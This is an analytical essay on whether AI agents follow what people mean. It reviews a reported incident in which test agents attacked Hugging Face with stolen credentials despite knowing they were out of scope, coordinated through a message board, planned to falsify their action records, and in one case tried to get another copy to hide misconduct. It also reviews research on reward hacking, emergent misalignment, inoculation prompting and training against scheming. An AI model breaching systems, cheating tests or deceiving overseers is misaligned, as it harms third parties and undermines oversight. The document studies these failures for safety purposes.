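OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They attacked Hugging Face because they understood what the test's designers wanted and expected someone to enforce it. They used their knowledge of that intention to plan around it, as a burglar uses knowledge of an alarm, and a literal optimiser uses facts about what people want in the same way.

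The agents' written reasoning is good evidence that many of them knew they had left their scope. METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often said they were out of scope. It found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another recognised a "massive real HF security breach", so it probably did not think everything was a simulation. It considered notifying someone but decided that there was no user to tell. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

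A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which it called social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Concern for people could therefore change what an agent did, but METR found that it rarely made a significant difference.

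This is the strongest evidence here for the fourth explanation, but "knowing and proceeding" doesn't fully describe what the agents did. Agents that joined the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated them as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Some of the agents may have been faithfully following what another agent meant instead of what OpenAI meant.

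Some agents deliberately risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. One agent that hesitated over such a sacrifice reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A literal optimiser of its own score would have had no reason to make such a sacrifice unless it expected something in return. These agents ignored what OpenAI meant, but they did not literally pursue the objective OpenAI had given them either, so they do not fit a division of systems into literal and faithful ones.

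About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote in its technical report (quoted in Reece 2026) that the agents rarely gave up on their tasks, even when success appeared impossible, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. Müller and Cannon had suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system might reflect on its goal and see that other things mattered more. The agents in the attack did reflect at length, but mostly about how to pass.

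### How often agents stay within scope

Incident reports mostly cover agents that misbehaved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a fuller count in an August 2026 report on its own cyber tests. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and reported none in the other 112 (92 per cent).

A rate for the July intrusion is much harder to calculate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the main message board were no more than 6 per cent. But the others may never have found the board, so their absence isn't evidence of restraint. METR also sampled other traces that agents had left in the same part of OpenAI's systems, and judged that over 90 per cent of the sample were related to cheating on cyber tasks. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

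AISI also ran a simulation in which agents could attack targets outside their scope. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more likely to leave its scope, or better at finishing the attacks it started. The rate of completed attacks depends on both propensity and skill, which Arghal and colleagues warn against confusing.

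Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. It doesn't show whether the model knew it was exceeding its scope, or how often it did so, since a model can be unreliable in this sense and still stay in scope most of the time.

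Many of these tests also created unusual conditions, very different from those faced by an agent that answers customers' emails. AISI's simulation ran Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI had also switched them off for Sol in July because they would have interfered with a test of hacking skill. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. Agents in ExploitGym were told to break into software, a large share of them were given tasks they couldn't complete, and some were allowed to run for days.

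Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. If a test accidentally gives an agent access to the real internet, the agent may mistake a real target for part of the exercise. Such a breach is weak evidence that the agent knowingly disobeyed, unless its reasoning shows that it knew the target was real.

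Missing safeguards are different, because they don't give an agent a false idea of what people want. Dung distinguishes a system that shares its designers' goals from one that behaves well because they control it. A classifier that blocks an attack is a form of control, and it can make an agent much safer to use. But the agent's attempt would still show that understanding its instructions wasn't enough to make it follow them. The impossible tasks are an intermediate case. They put pressure on the agents, but a faithful agent would have reported that it couldn't finish, as GPT-5 usually did when Zhong and colleagues gave it that option.

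### What a model's own words can establish

The fourth explanation depends on knowing what a model understood at a particular moment, and most of the evidence for that is text the model produced. The weakest evidence of this kind is the model's answers to questions asked afterwards, because a question may lead the model to consider something it had ignored, and models can be wrong about their own behaviour. METR found that models would claim never to do anything like reward hacking, because developers had trained them to be safe, and then do it.

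Reasoning written before the act is better evidence because of its timing. The agents also had an interest in not writing that they were out of scope, if anyone was going to penalise them for it. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, which METR considers valuable because such training would pressure a model to hide its intentions. In July, many agents planned to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning.

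Such reasoning can still mislead. It is terse and full of private shorthand, and a model may write "out of scope" because the phrase is common in texts about hacking, even if the thought has no influence on its decision. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive.

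METR worried that this made its picture of the agents too charitable. If so, the agents may have known more than METR reported. It also thought the copies might have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. Falsified records are a smaller concern. Agents disguised actions in at least 96 transcripts, but the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking inside a model. In the maze experiment, Arghal and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. The researchers could therefore judge the moves against the model's internal map instead of the true layout. A similar probe might detect whether an agent represents its user's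 objection while cheating. But a user's wishes are far more complicated than a position on a grid, and even a successful probe would show only that the agent had the information, not why it acted as it did.

For now, the most convincing evidence comes from changing the situation and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. There is a good case that o3 knowingly disobeyed, since it kept cheating after METR told it not to. The case is weaker for GPT-5 on short problems, where a clear instruction almost eliminated the cheating. For the July agents, the case rests mainly on their own reasoning, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and METR couldn't run it again under different conditions.

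### The distance from catastrophe

In 2025, METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign. The faked programs usually failed in ways that were easy to notice, and the models were open about what they had done. A break-in at a real company was much more serious, but still very far from killing people on a large scale or permanently taking control from them.

Part of the reason was that the agents wanted to pass a test or help others pass it, and the test would end within days. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's three investigators, wrote in a summary of the full report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some of the clearest exceptions involved misleading descriptions of malicious code. When Hugging Face revoked their access, several agents simply noted that their credentials had stopped working, and some decided to wait.

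Although the agents' goal was modest, 66 of the 100 whose motives METR classified showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials. Russell and Carlsmith expected systems to gather resources because resources help with almost any task, and these agents did so to pass an exam. They were much less inclined to protect themselves, as the sacrificed runs show.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and thought that limited capability did more than alignment to reduce the risk of current models causing a catastrophic loss of control. The July agents spent days looking for a general way to fool the scorer but did not find one, at least in the period METR studied. A large share of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. People could still intervene,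 which Wiener thought was the main protection against a machine that carries out the wrong wish.

That protection depends on noticing what agents are doing. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, since OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. There was already some cause for this worry, because OpenAI reported an incident to METR in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

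This reasoning seems open to the complaint that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made about Yudkowsky and Soares, that no result could count as good news. The complaint is fair if people measure only a fall in cheating, but less so if they also know what caused it. If developers repaired impossible tasks and gave agents an honest way to stop, less cheating would be good news, and Zhong and colleagues have already shown such an effect. If developers instead penalised every case they caught, the same fall could mean that agents were hiding their cheating better. METR says that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle this, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

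## How training changes the link between understanding and action

Watching a trained agent cheat can show that it knew its user would object, but not why that knowledge had so little effect. Training experiments can help explain this, because researchers can change one thing about how a model learns and see how it behaves afterwards. The most informative ones keep the behaviour in training the same and change only what it means.

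### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to do one bad thing could lead it to do many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer included a security flaw that the user hadn't requested, without mentioning it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of test questions, and to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled a coding task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open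 model built for programming.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups of models. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers as the first models, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that such a request lets a model account for the flawed code without assuming bad intentions.

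A simple calculation shows why the request could matter so much. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning out to have a malicious character rather than a helpful one. When nobody asks for a flaw, a malicious character inserts one in 50 per cent of its answers and a helpful character in 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the chance rises to about 5 per cent after one flawed answer and 71 per cent after two. When a teacher asks for flawed code, both characters supply it equally often, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may similarly favour whichever character best explains the examples.

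This supports part of what critics of the disaster stories believe. The users' reasons made a large difference to how the model behaved elsewhere, and they should have made none if its understanding of people were separate from its motives. But the link between understanding and motives also spread the damage beyond code. A model that didn't understand what hidden security flaws suggest about their author would probably have learned only to write insecure code.

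### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They used coding environments from the company's real training process in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. One trick was to make the program exit and report success before the tests ran. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research.

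The researchers then added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic said it had begun using this technique to train Claude. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations worked less well. It removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests of agents.

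The technique is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it in fine-tuning to stop a model from learning to write code that works only on the test cases. They asked for that kind of code during training and left the request out afterwards. The framing can vary. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes one prompt with a request to cheat at every opportunity because this helps the developers find weaknesses, and another with a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so egregiously.

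Training rewarded the models for passing tests, not for sabotaging research. The sabotage was therefore not an example of literal optimisation, and neither was the CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level.

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. In one version, the prompt described the reward hacks and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most settings.

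Broader misconduct appeared much less reliably. Four of the most misaligned runs in that version averaged only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent across the researchers' tests, and most of this came from one or two scenarios. In the main one, a trading assistant can expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One small model did this 65 per cent of the time after learning about the tricks from invented documents, but the largest model changed very little in the version with prompts.

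In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that could only be passed by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, its misconduct elsewhere rose. When a prompt permitted cheating, the model still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their own models. Learning to cheat can therefore worsen a model's wider behaviour, and permission can prevent this, but neither effect occurs in every model.

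### What the permission changes

MacDiarmid and colleagues think that giving models permission to cheat works by breaking an association they learn from human writing between cheating on a task and being untrustworthy in general. If so, the meaning of the act would be the deciding factor, but a permission prompt also changes other things.

A training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour also makes that behaviour more likely, which leaves less for training to change. In fine-tuning, the usual penalty for an answer to which the model gives probability p is −ln(p). If a model would write the cheating answer only 1 per cent of the time, the penalty is 4.6, and training pushes hard for a change. If the prompt raises that probability to 90 per cent, the penalty is only 0.1, and training pushes much less. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly elicited a behaviour before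 training were also the best at inoculating against it, which fits this explanation. It is compatible with an explanation based on the model's understanding of the prompt, because a model has to understand a request for the request to make the answer likely.

A less favourable possibility is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke examine seven experimental set-ups and argue that researchers can mistake this for a change in what the model has learned. They explain that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. Rewording the prompt during training reduced this effect but also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour.

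Dubiński and colleagues found signs of misalignment in Betley and colleagues' control group. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching, then asked it ordinary questions. It gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3 per cent. The original comparison therefore still holds for ordinary questions, but giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code did not make training on it entirely harmless.

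The researchers also trained a model to give answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it named itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used a formatting instruction from its training. Training it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually suppressed this behaviour when the prompt was absent, but putting the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Telling some of these models never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the behaviour back. A model that had learned from the prompt's meaning should have done the opposite, so these models had apparently learned partly from its wording.

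Anthropic's method may be less vulnerable, because the model learns from its own attempts and reasons in text before it answers. In fine-tuning experiments that imitated these conditions, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. With the permission prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers on other topics 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. The reasoning may help because it gives an innocent explanation for each false answer, which is some evidence that meaning does matter.

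*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests whether the problem can be repaired afterwards by restoring the permission prompt and training the model to answer as it would have without it. This is easy for developers who wrote the prompt, but it is harder to protect a model against triggers nobody has thought of, such as an instruction that shares only a few words with the prompt.

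### Beliefs that a model expresses but does not learn from

Permission has to be present while a model trains, which is a problem if developers don't control all of its later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to shape Llama's attitude to cheating beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model adopted this view on every measure they tried. It defended the view in debates and under hostile questioning, and became more approving of examples of its own cheating.

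The researchers then trained the model to cheat, without giving it permission in the prompt. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Ranges this separate would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. Part of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it more willing to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. But the result was similar when the researchers left out the blackmail test.

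In other cases, documents can shape what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating with specific ethical opinions that the model had not associated with it before, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. The documents failed only when they had to override an existing association. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different kind of early inoculation. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned answers outside that subject at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 without inoculation. That experiment used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why its result was more encouraging.

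Jose and Stastny's model is a problem for the critics' argument because it appeared to have exactly the understanding its trainers wanted. It could explain why cheating was compatible with good behaviour and defend that view against opponents. But a different association, probably learned much earlier, determined how it generalised from cheating. A model's stated view of an act is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will generalise from doing it.

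### Training on written rules

Developers can also try to strengthen the link between understanding and action directly, by training a model to reason about written rules before it answers. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that used it to train models against scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers would not accept.

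Tests of this kind of training are hard to interpret because a model may notice that it is being tested. Suppose a model schemes in 10 per cent of situations, and training teaches it to behave well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will scheme in only 1 per cent of tests but still in 10 per cent of real situations. Less scheming in tests could therefore mean that the model takes the rules more seriously, that it has become better at spotting tests, or both.

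Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, note that the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly when models later learned other skills by reinforcement learning. They tested a harder case, in which the later training rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

Researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The model had neither of the last two preferences at the start, so the researchers could use them to test whether it had absorbed the document. It learned the rules from synthetic documents, example answers and rewards for following them. By the end, it almost always chose the cheeses the constitution favoured.

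Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. In 60 steps of training, a version that had never learned the constitution went from answering 8 per cent to 82 per cent of such requests harmfully. The versions with a constitution reached only 60 per cent by then, but caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held them to 65 per cent. Even the slower change in versions with a constitution didn't come from the rule against harm, since a model that had learned a constitution without that rule changed about as slowly.

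The models still remembered their rules, but before 92 per cent of their harmful answers they argued that the rules didn't apply. One concluded that a shiv was "just a small weapon", and another that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because nobody would get physically hurt. The version without a constitution argued like this before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Reminding the models of their constitution left them far less cautious than they had been originally.

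Step 3 of the critics' argument assumes that a system works out what people mean and then acts accordingly. In these models, the reward determined the action, and the models interpreted the rule to match. This suggests that being able to interpret a rule is little protection when training rewards the wrong interpretation, though it doesn't prove that the models believed their excuses. Anthropic has reported similar behaviour outside the laboratory, in a Claude model that kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

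The constitution did have some lasting benefits. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The version without a constitution went from cheating on 3 per cent of one set of impossible tasks to 38 per cent, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat on such tasks. But on written tasks unlike those in training, such as composing a thank-you note to satisfy a faulty marking scheme, the models with a constitution cheated about half as often as the version without one. However, automated monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating in one set of coding tasks.

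Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give reasons for the rules, as Anthropic does with Claude. Some of their constitutions gave no reasons, some said only that the rules were binding, and some derived the rules from America's interests. The type of constitution made little difference. However, they acknowledge that other researchers have found benefits from giving reasons, and America's interests are an odd basis for a rule against harm. They trained only one small model, once per constitution, and rewarded rule-breaking far more heavily than any developer is likely to do deliberately. The experiment shows that rewards can override a constitution a model has learned, but not how much it would take in a larger model.

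### Systematic errors and inconsistent ones

The evidence so far concerns what causes a model to depart from what people meant, not whether the model then consistently pursues a different goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would persistently pursue the same wrong goal. A system that made a different mistake every time would be dangerous in another way.

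Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

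They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer.

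Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simple optimiser step by step. Larger models improved faster at aiming for the right target than at pursuing it consistently. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

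This is evidence against assuming that a capable system will pursue anything coherently. However, error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Some of the measurements are also weak evidence about goals. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the content of the answers varied, so a model that always meant to deceive but told a different lie each time would look inconsistent.

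Hägele and colleagues point out the most important limit of their findings. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They think the second part hardly mattered in their tasks, because those had correct answers, but they worry that with a badly specified objective it would come to dominate as models became better at everything else. Their findings are therefore somewhat reassuring about systems that form a strange goal of their own, but offer little reassurance about systems that get steadily better at pursuing a faulty proxy. The agents that tried for days to fool a scorer in July also show that today's systems can sometimes pursue an unwanted aim for a long time.

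### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Developers increasingly train models on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that this makes cheating a rational strategy. Suppose a user wants a model to derive the answers to 1,000 problems. The model can't, but it has a 20 per cent chance of finding each answer by guessing and checking. Because the reward doesn't depend on how the model found an answer, guessing earns about 200 rewards, while admitting that it can't derive the answers earns none.

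More training of this kind leads a model away from what people mean when it includes tasks on which cheating scores better than doing what the user wanted. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their coding tasks, the same type of training did not produce the misconduct they saw in models that had learned to cheat. Where such loopholes were common, understanding what was wanted did not stop the models in these experiments from learning to cheat, even after Golechha and colleagues told them not to and Khursheed and colleagues taught them a rule against it.

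The most direct remedy is to remove those tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi did this after noticing that early versions of its model tended to cheat. For instance, an agent asked to repair software might download a newer version and look up the fix. Xiaomi used a separate "hack agent" to search its training environments for leaks and weaknesses, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent could find no more. The company also added alignment data to earlier training and audited the model for cheating throughout. But the hack agent can find only the loopholes it is clever enough to exploit, and the model in training may become cleverer than the hack agent.

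Developers can also withhold rewards for cheating or penalise it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares these methods with inoculation prompting in Qwen3-4B, a very small model. The best of them performed about as well as training without loopholes. But withholding rewards and penalising cheating both depend on detection. If a detector catches 950 cheats out of 1,000, the 50 it misses still earn a reward, so training favours cheating that is hard to detect. Golechha and colleagues saw a related problem when they penalised models for drifting too far from their original behaviour. Some still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

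Permission prompts don't require anyone to detect cheating, which is a major advantage if future models cheat in ways that people can't recognise. Their weakness is that the model becomes skilled at cheating, and developers must trust it not to cheat, or do anything worse, once the permission is gone. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this trust is only partly justified.

None of these experiments tests a remedy on models with a wide range of capability. The strongest evidence that permission works comes from Anthropic's own models, and most of the independent tests used much smaller ones. A more capable model will find more loopholes and may be better at arguing that a rule doesn't cover them. But it will also be a better hack agent, so developers may be able to keep up with the loopholes by using it to search their training tasks before the next model sees them.

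## Whether there is a definite intended meaning to follow

All four positions assume that an instruction has an intended meaning, which a system can follow or ignore. This is a safe assumption when a developer asks for faster code, since she obviously doesn't want a slow program with an altered timer. It is less safe for an instruction like "reduce deaths from cancer", given to a system that can do things nobody has considered.

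### Four things a minister might have meant

Suppose a health minister gives that instruction to a powerful and obedient system. The philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), lists six things such a system could try to follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The minister's sentence means clearly different things under four of these.

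Read literally, the instruction covers only deaths from one cause, so the system could satisfy it by making every patient die of something else first. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes a similar machine that is told to cure cancer and proposes removing the tumour in a way that kills the patient. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers that nobody wants a system this literal.

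The minister intended that fewer people die of cancer and that the people saved go on living. But an intention can rest on a mistake. Suppose her budget will pay for one of two programmes. Screening would prevent 1,000 cancer deaths among people in their eighties and give each of them two more years. A new treatment would prevent 200 deaths among children and give each of them 60 more years. She meant to prevent as many deaths as possible, so a system that follows her intention chooses screening. If she saw that screening adds 2,000 years of life and the treatment adds 12,000, she might well choose the treatment. Gabriel uses the term "informed preference" for what she would want if she were rational and informed.

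The minister's interests may also differ from her informed preferences. Suppose many smokers, including her, would keep smoking even if they fully understood the risks. A system that followed their informed preferences would leave tobacco on sale, while one that served their interests might ban it.

Gabriel doesn't think any of these is enough alone. A rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone, and stealing may be in a person's interest without being right. He prefers principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. These principles may be the best way to decide what a system should be allowed to do, but they limit the minister's instruction without showing what she meant by it.

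### Why ordinary requests seem clear

A hospital director who received the same instruction would hardly notice these differences. Killing patients would never occur to her, and she knows roughly what the minister would accept because doctors have argued for decades about screening, children's treatment and tobacco. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) observes that a system usually has to decide some details its user left out, however much the user conveys. People constantly fill in such details for one another, and shared background makes it easy.

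A person can exclude an option without having thought of it. A woman who asks her neighbour to water her plants has probably never considered seawater, but her request rules it out, because she wants the plants to live and would reject seawater however he put the question. In the same way, a system that ended cancer by killing everyone would violate the minister's instruction, even if she had never imagined such a plan.

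Some unconsidered cases have no intended answer. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its makers had cars and buses in mind, and they chose peace and quiet over those. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rule-makers have never weighed quiet against children's pleasure, so they have no earlier decision to apply. Hart calls this a "relative indeterminacy of aim". They have to make a fresh choice, which makes their aim more definite.

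Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the apparently clear cases depend on purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a military truck in perfect working order that some patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. Schauer points out that the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law is very different from what its drafters had in mind. This suggests that a system could fill gaps in the minister's instruction by following the purpose that reasonable people would see in it. But this works only where reasonable people agree, and they might not agree about the toy car.

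A more radical argument, from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, is that past use doesn't settle any new case. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, everything she has done fits addition, but it also fits "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for anything else. Nothing in her past use shows that 68 plus 57 should be 125 and not 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models.

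Kripke's problem applies equally to every word anyone uses, so it isn't special to powerful machines. His own solution is more helpful here. On his account, an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. People correct one another's sums every day, but they have had no chance to do the same for options that no one has encountered.

### An option nobody has considered

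Suppose the system finds an inherited genetic change that prevents almost all cancers by slowing cell growth. It would also slow children's growth, so childhood would last until age 30. Did the minister's instruction cover this?

She has never thought about it. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans that are typically partial, which people fill in as needed. Her past choices don't help much either, because they show only her preferences among options she has faced. She may not have an informed preference either. If she first meets families who have lost someone to cancer, she may approve of the change, but if she first meets parents worn out by caring for small children, she may reject it. If her answer depends on the order in which she learns the facts, no fact about her today determines what she meant.

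Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this difficulty would be normal with a superintelligent system. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he worries that the system would have options that people could not have dreamed of and that fit human concepts badly. He sets aside whether it would want to obey and, largely, whether it would take instructions too literally. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, meaning that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts.

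He tells the story through short memoirs by the humans. In one, they build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but when a disease arrives they can do nothing because they have no science. In another, they have studied disease and can answer the ants' questions, but are not allowed to act. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection, and the colonies die. Elsewhere the ants' designers, so to speak, have made the anthill sacred and left everything else unspecified. The humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect one species on one planet, and the ants never spread to other worlds because that might require changing the anthill slightly.

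The last memoir is the most relevant to intended meaning. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question makes sense, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be like actual ants. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

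The analogy is less convincing about new means than about new ends. Ants cannot understand an antifungal drug, but it keeps their colony alive, which is what they were already working for. People likewise accept anaesthetics without knowing how they work. However, an incomprehensible method may also have incomprehensible side effects, and somebody has to decide whether those are acceptable.

How far the system surpasses people also matters. Conitzer considers the possibility that determined study could nearly close the gap, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He sees little reason for confidence in this, and points out that people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But ants have no language in which to discuss a difficult choice, while a minister has advisers, books and time. Conitzer's argument is strong if the gap is as wide as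 the one between ants and people, though it gives much less reason to despair of instructing a system that is merely cleverer than any person.

### Asking the person

The obvious reply is that the system should ask. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes building this into the objective by adding a term to the usual reward:

β × I(user's intent; action)

Here *I* measures how much an action, such as asking a question, reduces the system's uncertainty about what the user wants, and β sets how much that reduction is worth. A question that decides between two equally likely readings reduces uncertainty by one bit. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) notes that current models seldom ask about requests even though many are ambiguous, so they need some such incentive.

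Asking takes time. If the system meets 1,000 unsettled choices a day and each takes ten minutes to answer, the minister needs about 21 people answering questions for eight hours a day, and those people have to agree with one another. A system that knows more about human wishes can ask fewer questions. Arbital gives the example of a system with a general notion of human health, which would already plan to seal the blood vessels it cuts.

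But people become careless when they are asked fewer questions. Arbital warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the system is right so often that its users stop checking. At 99 per cent reliability, about 100 of every 10,000 unchecked plans would be bad, compared with about one in every 100 million at 99.999999 per cent.

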